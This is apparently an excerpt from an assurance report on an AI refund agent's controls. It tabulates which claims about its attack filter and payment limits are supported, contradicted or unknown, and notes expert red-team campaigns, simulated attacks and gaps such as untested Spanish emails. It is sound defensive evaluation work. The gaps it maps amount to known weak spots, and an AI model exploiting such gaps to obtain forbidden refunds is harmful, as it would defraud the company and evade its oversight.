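| The filter blocks the known test attacks | Supported | It blocked all 600 on each of 90 nights, but they came from only 30 templates |
| The payment service refuses refunds above the ceiling or on another customer's order | Supported | It refused every such request, by every route, with the filter off |
| The settings recorded on 1 January applied all quarter | Contradicted | Someone loosened the threshold from the evening of 12 February to the morning of 15 February |
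| The filter blocks at most 1 harmless email in 1,000 | Contradicted | A random sample of 400 alarms implies about 10 in 1,000 |
| At most 1 campaign in 200 obtains a forbidden refund | Unsupported | Ten expert campaigns failed, and the same testers beat a weakened copy in 9 of 10, but a success rate as high as 26% is still possible |
| How many forbidden refunds the company paid | Unknown | Monitoring found none, but staff noticed only 10 of 40 planted refunds, so an average of 12 a quarter is possible |
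| How well the filter detects attacks in Spanish | Unknown | The suite has no Spanish emails, though a fifth of customers write in Spanish |
| How many emails clerks forwarded past the filter | Unknown | Nobody kept a record |

> **Evidence not counted:** The company also ran 10,000 simulated attacks against filter 3.1, and about 3.2% ended in a forbidden refund. The company should repeat them with filter 3.2 and have people check a sample of the scorer's verdicts.
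>
> **Needed to support the main claim:** Attackers who match the threat model must run about 600 independent campaigns without causing a forbidden refund.
>
> **Decision:** The head of finance decides whether the agent may keep paying refunds without a clerk's approval.
>
> **Expiry:** This finding should not be used to judge current performance after 20 August 2027, or after any earlier change to the model, prompt, filter, threshold, tools or data sources. It also expires for the affected controls if a new kind of attack appears or a forbidden refund occurs.
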